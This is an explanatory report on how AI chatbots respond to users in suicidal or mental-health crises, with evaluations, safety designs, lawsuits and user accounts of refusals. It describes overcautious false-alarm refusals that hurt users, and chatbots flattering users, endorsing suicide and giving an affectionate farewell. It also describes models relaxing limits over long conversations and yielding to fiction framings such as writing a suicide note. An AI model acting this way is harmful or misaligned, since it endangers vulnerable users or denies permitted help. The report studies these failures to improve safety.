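The hardest test used real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users had shared anonymously through the app's feedback button. Older Claude models had sometimes handled these conversations badly. Anthropic asked each newer model to continue them as though it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. A model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written, so to recover it has to depart from those replies. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus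 4.1 36%. The 91% measures recovery from a bad start, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.5 would respond well to a real person from the beginning.

A related test in the same post had a much worse result. Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. The company attributes the difference to a trade-off. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. Someone in despair may need both warmth and disagreement, for instance when they insist that their family would be better off without them.

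Without a system prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 86% in 2025 and Fable 5.1 scored 60% in 2026, but the scores may not be directly comparable. Anthropic regularly updates its evaluations and cautions that even the same model's score can change from one system card to the next, so the newer test may simply be harder. Some of the decline may still be real, because in June 2026 Anthropic reported regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with through the system prompt. Running Opus 4.5 on the 2026 test would show how much of the difference comes from the test itself.

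### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October, reported on new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The research was apparently *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from Scale AI published the same month, and its details are less alarming than the article's headline.

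Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they revised a model's draft list of things a good reply should do and weighted the items by importance. The researchers tested 25 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A panel of three language models, at least one of which was among the 25, judged whether each final reply met each item. A model's score is the weight of the items it met divided by the total weight. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies the clinicians prepared with the list in front of them scored 98.7%.

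| What the items cover | Median model | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving resources the person can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models perform best when they should hold back and worst when they need to act. The disclaimer figure deserves little weight because the template for the drafts put a disclaimer item in every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. The models' weakness in de-escalation is a more serious problem.

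In 36,337 scored conversations, a model met every item for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), it then missed at least one item about resources. Missing an item might mean that the model gave no help at all, or that it gave a general crisis line where the clinician wanted a specialised one. To find out which, Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the 12,824 cases. They found that 94.5% offered some route to human help at some point, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is representative, a model that had recognised the crisis offered no route to help at any point in about 2% of conversations, and none in the final reply in about 6%.

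Scoring only the final reply makes the models look somewhat worse. In 21% of the longer cases in the sample, the model had offered a way to get help earlier and did not repeat it in the final reply. A person who already has that information may not need it in every message, but may well need it again if their danger has just increased.

Longer replies also tend to score higher because they meet more items. The model with the most best-in-class results typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moves it from first to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes many words, but a person in a panic may not read a reply that long.

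The researchers also tested whether the models could tell a better reply from a worse one. They paired each reply that had missed an item with one that met it, and asked the model that had missed the item which it would rather send. For 85% of the missed items, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the item when shown the item's wording, but did not prefer that reply otherwise. It was unable to tell the two replies apart for only 4.1%. This suggests that the models missed items more because of what training had taught them to favour than because they lacked ability. It does not prove that the clinicians' version was better, and the models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it.

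Refusal rates are a poor measure of how well a model declines and redirects, because a test that counts refusals as successes would also count every case where the model returned nothing. One of the 25 models, as its provider served it, returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to safety filtering. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

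All of these conversations were about suicide or self-harm, and models do worse when the danger is less obvious. Mpathic, a company that builds AI safety tests, had 50 clinicians design 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than murkier cases, and did worse on eating disorders, where a user may present the problem as discipline or fitness. Transluce found a similar weakness across more than 50,000 simulated conversations. According to Axios, newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. This failure would put the woman who wants help with a goodbye message at risk.

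### What happens in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safety training can degrade in long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or why. One plausible cause is that each reply becomes part of the text the model continues from, so one small concession makes the next more likely. Opus 4.1's 36% on the prefilled conversations fits this explanation.

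It is hard to measure how much models get worse as a conversation goes on. In DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single messages, but the multi-turn conversations may have been harder to begin with, and nearly all had only three user messages. The researchers also asked clinicians to mark where a conversation went wrong, but the clinicians agreed barely more than chance would predict, and the researchers withdrew the analysis.

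They also released 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately pushed a small Google model towards failure. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. A determined tester can therefore usually get a violation from that model over 40 exchanges, but the labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when it failed. Anthropic's policy experts saw something similar in Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Across several kinds of harmful request, it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

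A model can also become more distant as a conversation goes on. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues studied OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. They wrote a statement for each of seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, and put the statements in five random orders to make five fictional clients. Forty-three therapists and trainees played the clients, rewording each statement and marking each reply before sending the next statement. They marked 829 replies in total for five things: naming the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the person to seek support, giving a specific resource and inviting them to keep talking.

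OLMo's replies nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support. Only 14% invited further conversation, while 41% gave a specific resource. Invitations became rarer in later turns. For a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% at the seventh turn, about a sixth of the chance at the first.

Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and warn that it could feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed something painful. The model did improve in one respect, becoming more likely to name the risk as the disclosures mounted. Each turn added one more risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more alarming one. A model that had learned to refer serious cases to professionals would produce much the same pattern, even if the effects of its training did not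 weaken. The study covers one open model in five sequences, and Judd and colleagues caution that the rates may not apply to other models.

Sources disagree about whether fewer invitations to continue are bad. Judd and colleagues treat such an invitation as part of a good reply and cite research that asking about suicide does not plant the idea. Common Sense Media criticises Claude for asking follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges, arguing that the aim in a mental health crisis should be a quick handover to people. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because follow-up questions serve different purposes. "Are you safe right now?" keeps the person talking and helps to establish how urgent the handover is, while a question about how the week went mostly prolongs the chat. A count of invitations includes both kinds of question without separating them.

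While a model writes, its internal state is a long list of numbers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far this state lies along one direction, which separates the model's usual assistant character from other roles it could play. A high value means the model is close to the assistant character, and a falling value means it is drifting away. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into numbers representing their meaning and used regression to find which kinds of message came before high or low values.

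Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and how-to advice kept the models close to the assistant persona. Drift followed emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and pressure on the model to describe its inner experience. One disclosure, about hands that shook too badly in a pottery class, was far from a crisis. The training that makes a model a steady assistant may therefore be least reliable in the conversations where people most need it. The analysis shows a correlation, and drift does not in itself make a reply bad. A model may be right to sound less like a technical helpdesk when someone is grieving. The danger is that it may also become less likely to disagree with them or refer them to help.

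Starting a new conversation does not solve the problem, because it may lack the evidence of danger. Common Sense Media's testers showed signs of suicidal thinking in one chat, and Claude refused to give them information about harmful substances. When they asked again in a new chat, Claude answered in detail, even with its memory feature on.

### When the model is playing someone else

Role-play combines two of the things that came before drift, emotional disclosure and writing in another voice. It also makes distress harder to recognise. Characters in fiction despair, say goodbye and die, and a user may be writing a tragedy or using one to express their own distress. Common Sense Media's testers got Claude to write a realistic suicide note by presenting it as part of a story. A novelist might need that note, so refusing every such request would fail people with an ordinary reason to ask.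 The rest of what the user has said is better evidence of whether they are in distress, but a model playing a character may give it too little weight.

The persona can make things worse. Suppose an app's system prompt describes a jealous partner who hates it when the user spends time with other people. If the user writes that she wants to die, a model that played the role faithfully would discourage her from calling anyone. The model can respond well only if its own values override the persona's. The gruff sea captain from the first section is easier, because a captain could plausibly tell a sailor to get help. But a helpline number from a fictional captain may look like part of the fiction, so the model may have to drop the role for at least a few sentences to make clear that the number is real.

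Dropping the role interrupts users who were only telling a story, and some resent it. When the signs are weak, a short question outside the story is a reasonable compromise: "Stepping out of the story for a moment, is any of this about you?" If the answer is no, the model can go back to playing the captain. This works only if the model still treats the captain as a role, and drift can make that less likely. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, and had noted a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5.

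The claude.ai system prompt partly corrected this as well, but a companion app built on the same model would use its own prompt, which would include a persona. Unless the developer writes instructions for when to drop the role, Fable 5.1's 60% without a system prompt is probably a better guide to such an app than its 94% on claude.ai. A persona with an instruction never to break character could lower the figure further.

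## Designs that combine the two, from banners to ended chats

A company can let the model respond in character and still have a separate program step in when a conversation turns dangerous. The mildest designs put a notice beside the model's reply. Others replace the reply with a script, bring in a person or close the chat. A stronger interruption gives more protection against a bad reply, but the user loses more when the model would have replied well.

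### A banner beside the reply

On claude.ai, a classifier scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, the app shows a banner with ways to reach human help, and Claude keeps replying. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly".

The trigger is deliberately broad. Under Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm, the system also checks for users seeking advice on helping someone else, and for fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A novelist writing a suicide scene may get a helpline notice, which she can dismiss with no consequences for her account. Anthropic would "rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity", which is reasonable when a wrongly shown notice takes only a second or two to dismiss.

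The banner links to services near the user, drawn from a directory that ThroughLine maintains for more than 170 countries. In the United States, these include 988 and the Crisis Text Line. Claude may also direct people to a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit. The plan is a short personal guide to the user's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and takes about five minutes to make. Anthropic doesn't send the conversation to the helplines or to Koko. This protects privacy, but the person has to contact the helpline and explain everything again.

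A banner is also useful during role-play, because a notice outside the conversation is clearly not part of the story. But the protocol covers only Anthropic's consumer app, so a companion app built on the same model would need its own banner.

The protocol does not specify whether Claude is told when a banner appears. If Claude isn't told, a user who types "stop showing me that number" may get a confused reply, or an invented explanation like the ones ChatGPT gave Brooks. The developer could prevent this by adding a line about the banner to the text the model receives. But a model with this information might rely on the banner and stop making its own referrals.

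Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. That spares people from seeing the same notice after every message, but someone who dismisses it while feeling low and becomes suicidal 40 minutes later will not see it again in time. The referral then has to come from Claude, and DistressBench found that models often don't repeat a helpline they gave earlier. Both safeguards can therefore fail at the same time. Letting the banner return early when the classifier's score rises sharply would solve much of this problem. Anthropic's help page mentions no such exception, though it gives an address where users can find a helpline at any time.

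### A script in place of the reply

Some mental health chatbots keep dangerous messages away from the language model. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, which reviews 21 studies from 11 countries, describes one such system, a personal assistant by Vossen and colleagues. Rasa, a program that sorts messages by what the user seems to want, reads each message first and passes ordinary supportive conversation to ChatGPT. If Rasa detects suicide or self-harm, the assistant bypasses ChatGPT and shows a prewritten response that directs the user to crisis lines.

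ChatGPT can't write a harmful reply to a message it never receives, so the bypass gives a firmer guarantee than a check on the model's draft. But the guarantee covers only the messages Rasa catches. Any disclosure Rasa misses goes to ChatGPT, which Vossen and colleagues had not fine-tuned for this work.

The bypass can also leave the model without context it needs later. Suppose a student writes that he is thinking about killing himself, reads the script, and then types, "I called them and the line was busy. What now?" Rasa may classify this message as safe and pass it on. If the app sends ChatGPT only this message and the earlier ones ChatGPT handled, ChatGPT can't tell whom he called and may suggest trying again in the morning. The app could include the disclosure and the script, but then ChatGPT would be handling the subject that the bypass was supposed to keep from it.

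The generative version of Woebot checks both the user's requests and the model's replies. A classifier first filters out inappropriate requests. The system then looks for an answer in Woebot's own library of mental health material, and a fine-tuned model writes the reply, filling any gaps in the library. Another set of classifiers checks the reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm language before the user sees it. If Woebot detects risk in a user's message, it directs them to helplines and crisis resources.

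Woebot's developers tested the system with up to 42 invented users before its trial and found no clinical advice, diagnoses or offensive language. During the trial, they recorded four cases of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. A clean result from 42 invented users is weak evidence that uncommon errors are absent. If each user had a 5% chance of exposing a fault, all 42 would still pass about 12% of the time (0.95⁴²).

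HopeBot had no separate check. It relied on written instructions to GPT-3.5, now an old model, and answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance when it should have directed the user to emergency care. The review concludes that designs with several layers of protection appeared to consistently outperform simpler ones. This is plausible, but the studies tested different chatbots on different people, and only two reported formal monitoring for harmful events. Five also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so a crisis script could show no failures in those studies because hardly anyone triggered it.

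### Handing over to a person

A person can take over inside the chat or contact the user some other way. In the trial of Therabot, another chatbot in the review, clinicians supervised every response and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. The user stays in the same conversation, but somebody has to read all of it, and the reviewers doubt this could work on a large scale.

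With Sona, the wellbeing chatbot whose classifier reads finished conversations, clinicians contact people directly. In April 2026, Glasner and colleagues used only a questionnaire to trigger alerts. It asked how often in the past two weeks participants had thought about being better off dead or hurting themselves, and any answer above "not at all" raised an alert. In July, they added the classifier for a new group.

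A participant whose answer raised an alert saw a message right away saying that a team member would be in touch and giving details of the 988 line. The clinicians got a notification in Slack, a workplace messaging app, and the first one free called the participant. The clinician asked a standard set of questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and made a safety plan if one was needed. If the participant didn't answer, the team emailed crisis resources and called up to three more times over the next three days.

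| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
| Participants with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Total alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Participants whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Average time from alert to first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Clinicians also began sending text messages in July, but these probably explain little of the increase in people reached. The success rate per alert was 35% (98 of 284), only slightly above April's 31%, and many July participants set off more than one alert, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them. Texts accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. Email did much worse, with only 2 of the 56 people emailed in April acknowledging the message.

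The response times are impressive, but the July average covers only the 91 alerts whose response times the researchers could calculate. Clinicians also worked only on weekdays, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. The classifier checked conversations only after they ended, so until then participants depended on Sona's replies. Sona had instructions to respond to direct disclosures and to ask about safety when indirect signs, such as hopelessness and giving possessions away, appeared together.

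Only one participant told a clinician that they were thinking of suicide at that moment. This participant had set off an alert at the start of the study, but calls, emails and texts had all failed to reach them. A month later the questionnaire raised another alert. The participant again didn't answer the phone, but they replied to a text and described concrete plans. They declined a safety plan and their emergency contact couldn't be reached, so the clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Local police visited the participant, who denied any intention of suicide and stayed at home.

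The case shows how useful a handover can be, since a human reached someone with a plan. But the first contact took a month and led to a visit from the police, which some people in this position would dread.

Seven participants gave interviews afterwards. Most appreciated the contact, but several were surprised that a real person had called, including some who remembered the app's warning that this could happen. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger on the phone. The interviews included only people whom clinicians had reached, so they leave out the views of the others, some of whom may have been avoiding the call.

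This model of handover would be hard to copy at ChatGPT's scale, where roughly 1.8 million users a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If calling and record-keeping took half an hour per user, the work would require 22,500 people working 40 hours a week, before counting false alarms. A company of that size would have to reserve calls for a small share of cases or refer people to existing services.

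Sona stayed open to people after an alert, and many of the people clinicians never reached kept using it. In April, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation, and in July 55 of the 99 did. Together they had nearly 1,000 more conversations. Glasner and colleagues caution that using the app doesn't show that someone is safe. But if Sona had locked its chat after an alert, these 103 people would have had neither the chatbot nor contact with a clinician.

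The classifier receives records of earlier alerts. The study doesn't establish whether the chat model also receives them, so a participant who returned after talking to a clinician may have had to tell Sona about the call.

### Locking or ending the chat

Clare R, another chatbot in the review, blocks further use of the app when its system detects a safety concern, and directs the user to crisis services. A separate model filters both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and deliberately flags too many so that human reviewers can check the flagged messages. The review does not say how long the block lasts or what score triggers it. Flagging too much is sensible when a person reviews the result, but if the same threshold also triggered the lock, many people in no danger would lose access.

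Claude can also end a chat, but Anthropic added this ability mainly for the model's sake. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced the feature for both models in its consumer apps in August 2025. It is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but in tests before release Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Letting it leave was an easy precaution in case its welfare matters.

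Claude may end a chat only when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive conversation, or when the user asks it to. These cases are rare. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a journalist who tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat, but the model kept responding. Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

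The model, rather than an external filter, decides to end the chat, so it can take the whole conversation into account. The app then enforces the decision by refusing new messages in that chat. The user can immediately start another chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, which saves people from losing a long conversation. These options also make the feature nearly useless for keeping someone away from a conversation that is harming them. To do that, a company would need a waiting period that also applies to new chats.

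### The argument for hanging up

James O'Donnell, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, argued in October 2025 that chatbots should sometimes end conversations to protect the user. He thinks their endless supply of agreeable, authoritative text can feed delusions and make mental health crises worse. A chatbot that never stops doesn't give people the time to reconsider that they get when friends get tired, go home or lose patience.

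In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine want a court to make OpenAI, among other things, end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. They sued in August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide that spring after discussing it with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from his family.

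The family also points out that ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted material but let the conversations about self-harm continue. This is good evidence that OpenAI can enforce a firm limit when it wants to. But a chatbot that refuses to reproduce song lyrics normally leaves the chat open, so the comparison supports blocking particular replies more than it supports ending conversations.

In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that the company also cited misuse of the product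 and Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for much of what others post.

The figure of 100 referrals supports OpenAI's case less than it first seems to. It shows that ChatGPT kept detecting danger and did not simply ignore the subject. But the family's lawyers say that other messages discouraged him from seeking help, and both claims can be true. Someone who has ignored a suggestion 100 times is also unlikely to follow it the next time. That is a good argument for trying something else, but the alternatives included a call from a person or an alert to his parents.

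No court had settled the matter by the start of December 2026. Early that year, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the Raine case with similar ones from across California, so that one court could handle their shared issues. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. Murphy paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could stretch for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the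 law can hold OpenAI responsible.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal's blog post, says it is unclear whether courts will extend this rule to chatbots, and treats causation as the central question. A win for the family would not in itself show that ending chats saves lives, because a jury could find ChatGPT defective because of what it wrote without deciding that it should have stopped replying.

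### The argument for staying

Anthropic instructs Claude to keep talking to people at imminent risk. According to its protocol, Claude is designed to remain supportive and encourage contact with other people, drawing on approaches to crisis intervention that try to reduce isolation, help people regulate their emotions and make sure they feel heard. Ending the chat works against all of these aims, because someone who has just admitted to wanting to die, perhaps for the first time, sees the listener leave in response.

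People may also learn to hide what they are thinking. If the word "suicide" closes the chat, a user can leave it out next time or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Glasner and colleagues similarly worry that some Sona participants may have reported fewer suicidal thoughts because they knew an honest answer could bring a phone call. Ending the chat would presumably deter honest answers more than a call would, at least for someone who values the chatbot's company.

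This argument has weaknesses too. The evidence for keeping someone talking comes largely from conversations between people, and a trained counsellor is less likely than a model to agree with someone's delusions for three weeks. Crisis lines also end some calls. Staying in the conversation helps only if the model says something useful, and in Anthropic's own tests, which it ran without the system prompt, its models still handled some longer conversations about suicide badly.

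### Whether the two sides mean the same people

Much of this disagreement comes from discussing two kinds of crisis at once. A delusion can build over weeks of conversation in which no single message looks like an emergency, while acute suicidality may give a company only minutes to respond. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the coordinated lawsuits involve both, with claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and claims that it endorsed suicidal thoughts. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine's case alongside that of Brooks, the man who became paranoid during his three weeks with ChatGPT.

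O'Donnell's argument is strongest for someone like Brooks. The chatbot's agreement was a large part of the problem, and each reply gave him more material to build on. Stopping the replies would have removed a cause of the harm, and a few days without them might have sent him to someone who would disagree with him. He might well have been angry or upset, but he had no obvious emergency that required the chatbot that night. Anthropic's exception for imminent risk would not clearly have covered him. Its chat-ending feature, which is meant for abusive users, wouldn't have helped him because he could have opened a new chat at once.

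The cause of a suicidal crisis often lies outside the chat. If the chatbot ended the conversation with the man in the previous section, he would still have lost his shop and would still have the tablets. The model can refuse to tell him how many are dangerous and keep talking with him. The Raines' proposed rule would end the conversation when a user discusses a method. Discussing a method is a sign of greater danger, so the rule would tend to cut people off just as they became more likely to need help.

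Unlike a refusal, ending the chat stops a user from rephrasing a request until the model or the filter makes a mistake. But this works only if the user can't start another chat, and locking the whole account would also cut off the supportive replies. A narrower measure would block all further discussion of methods but let the model keep talking about everything else.

The hardest cases for Anthropic's position are those where the model is making the crisis worse. Zane Shamblin, whose family is also suing, told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* recounts that ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell. Ending the chat would have been better, and a reply that tried to keep him alive would have been better still. A company might get such a reply by using a safety router to hand the conversation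 to another model, so the choice between a harmful conversation and no conversation is partly a result of how the service is built.

Delusion and suicidality can also occur in the same person. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs allege ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. These are allegations, but any policy has to allow for the progression they describe, from delusion to suicidality.

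OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if everyone in the second group were also in the first, about 0.08% of users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent but not of psychosis or mania. A rule designed around delusional spirals would therefore be the wrong rule for at least about half of the people who may be planning suicide.

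Choosing the action by the stage of the crisis makes more sense than sorting people into two types. While a delusion is growing and nobody seems to be in immediate danger, the service could have the model disagree, then impose a break, and finally end the chat with a waiting period that also applies to new chats. Once there are signs of imminent danger, the service should stop threatening to end the chat. The model should keep replying, refuse to give any information about methods, and urge the user to contact another person, while a banner or a clinician provides a route to help that doesn't depend on the model. Someone who moves from the earlier stage to the later one during a waiting period would need a way to resume chatting, or at least a helpline on the locked screen.

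This plan's weakness is that it relies on a classifier to recognise the change, and if the classifier misses it, a suicidal person would be locked out. A company could reduce the danger by testing breaks first on users with long, delusional conversations and no sign of suicidal thoughts. It could assign the breaks at random and ask both groups a week later how firmly they held the belief and whether they had talked to anyone about it. Randomly cutting off people who are close to suicide would be much harder to justify, so the case for staying with them will probably have to rest on less direct evidence.

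## What users report when a reply is withheld

The case for keeping a suicidal person in the conversation is based on the assumption that cutting them off does harm. Many people whom a chatbot refused while they were upset describe the refusal as painful, though some later decided it was right, and one preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones. They are describing the text they saw and seldom know whether a filter or the model wrote it, so their accounts are better evidence about abrupt or clumsy wording than about which component should refuse.

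### How people rate refusals

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of refusals in mental health conversations. In August 2025 the researchers surveyed people in the United States, including 32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, such as therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. They then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users (41%) had met a refusal while seeking support, but the respondents were volunteers, and people unhappy about a refusal may have been keener to take part.

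The survey also presented short scenarios in which a chatbot refuses someone. Respondents rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. They gave one rating for the first minutes or hours and another for the following days, weeks or months.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.07 |
| Users | 3.64 |
| Short-term effect, both groups | 3.49 |
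| Long-term effect, both groups | 4.07 |

These averages are close to neutral, but opinions varied widely. The users' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.92 on a seven-point scale. The 0.43 gap between professionals and users could easily be chance, since its margin of error would be about one point in either direction if each respondent counted once. The long-term ratings are also predictions about how someone else would feel, because nobody followed a refused user for weeks.

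The choice of scenarios probably pulled the ratings down. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and news sites, and only 18 of the 2,791 results described a relevant refusal. They condensed these into seven scenarios. As they acknowledge, people mostly post about bad experiences, and people helped by a refusal have little reason to write about it. The average rating was still near neutral, which is less negative than one might expect from this selection.

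The researchers used the interviews to divide the experience into five phases: the expectations a user brings, the encounter with the refusal, its wording, the referral that often comes with it, and what the user does afterwards. Standard refusal tests mostly cover the encounter, by checking whether the model refused the right messages. The interviews suggest that much of the hurt depends on the other four phases.

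### Expectations and false alarms

One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles about people's conversations with AI characters and hearing about his friends' wonderful chats with it. He was angry when it would not discuss something. Another man regarded it as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help him in an online quarrel. A woman with a disability used ChatGPT for company to save her energy for the people she could see. She said that without it she would not suddenly have a full social life and would just be lonelier.

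The same refusal can therefore hurt some of these people much more than others. Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal should count as worse if the service first encouraged intimacy and never mentioned its limits. Both users and professionals wanted the service to explain those limits at the start. One professional compared this to telling new patients that she must act if she thinks they are going to kill themselves. Another suggested something like a medicine label, which would include signs that the chatbot has started to do harm.

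Several of the refusals users described look like false alarms. A man in his late sixties or older remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice, which he had not asked for, and that he should see a doctor. He began to feel that the chatbot was no longer on his side, and to wonder what the company might do with what he had said. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when she got the message "I can't break curses for you." She found the redirections that followed insulting.

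Users whose messages are wrongly flagged may feel accused. They wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, and the professionals had a similar instinct. One of them discussed a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine. She understood why a chatbot would disengage, but in her own practice she would ask what the person hoped to get from it. The answer might be that a landlord had offered to accept the drug in place of rent. Another described how clinicians ask whether someone has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means, and become more concerned with each yes. A fixed notice can't ask these questions and act on the answers, so this advice favours letting the model reply, provided that it asks good questions.

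### Shame, loss and a preference for bluntness

A woman who used ChatGPT for company said, "The first time the guardrails hit you, this feels awful." She felt shame when it told her she had brought up something inappropriate. A man who regarded it as a friend became angry and sad, and said he felt like he "was losing a friend". One professional warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

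*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most valued the chatbot as a safe and patient listener, and a majority said that its safety measures had disrupted this. Li, an 18-year-old in the United Kingdom, said that when the AI rejects you after you show a big emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Siddals and colleagues note that these rejections were the closest their participants came to reporting harm. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) collects accounts of psychological harm from chatbots. Tang and colleagues cite it for refusal-like exchanges that users experienced as a "denial of service" and that left them feeling abandoned or invalidated, but note that refusals were only one of many problems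 it describes.

None of this shows how common such experiences are. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed students and the general population and found that negative experiences of any kind were uncommon. Siddals and colleagues' participants had volunteered, mostly had milder conditions, and used the chatbots of early 2024. They also wanted safety measures to be improved rather than removed.

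Surprisingly, the woman who had felt such shame came to prefer hard refusals, because "they're easy to identify" and she knew at once that something she had said had triggered the system. Soft refusals seemed kinder at first, but over time she learned to recognise their stock phrases in paragraphs that supposedly continued the conversation. She felt that these phrases polluted the voice she relied on for support.

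This is a problem for in-character responses. A model that declines in its usual voice may hide that it is declining, and a user who notices this may start to doubt the rest of what it writes. But her complaint is about concealment, and a warm reply doesn't have to conceal anything. "I won't give you a number", from the reply to the man with the sleeping tablets, is as clearly a refusal as an error message is.

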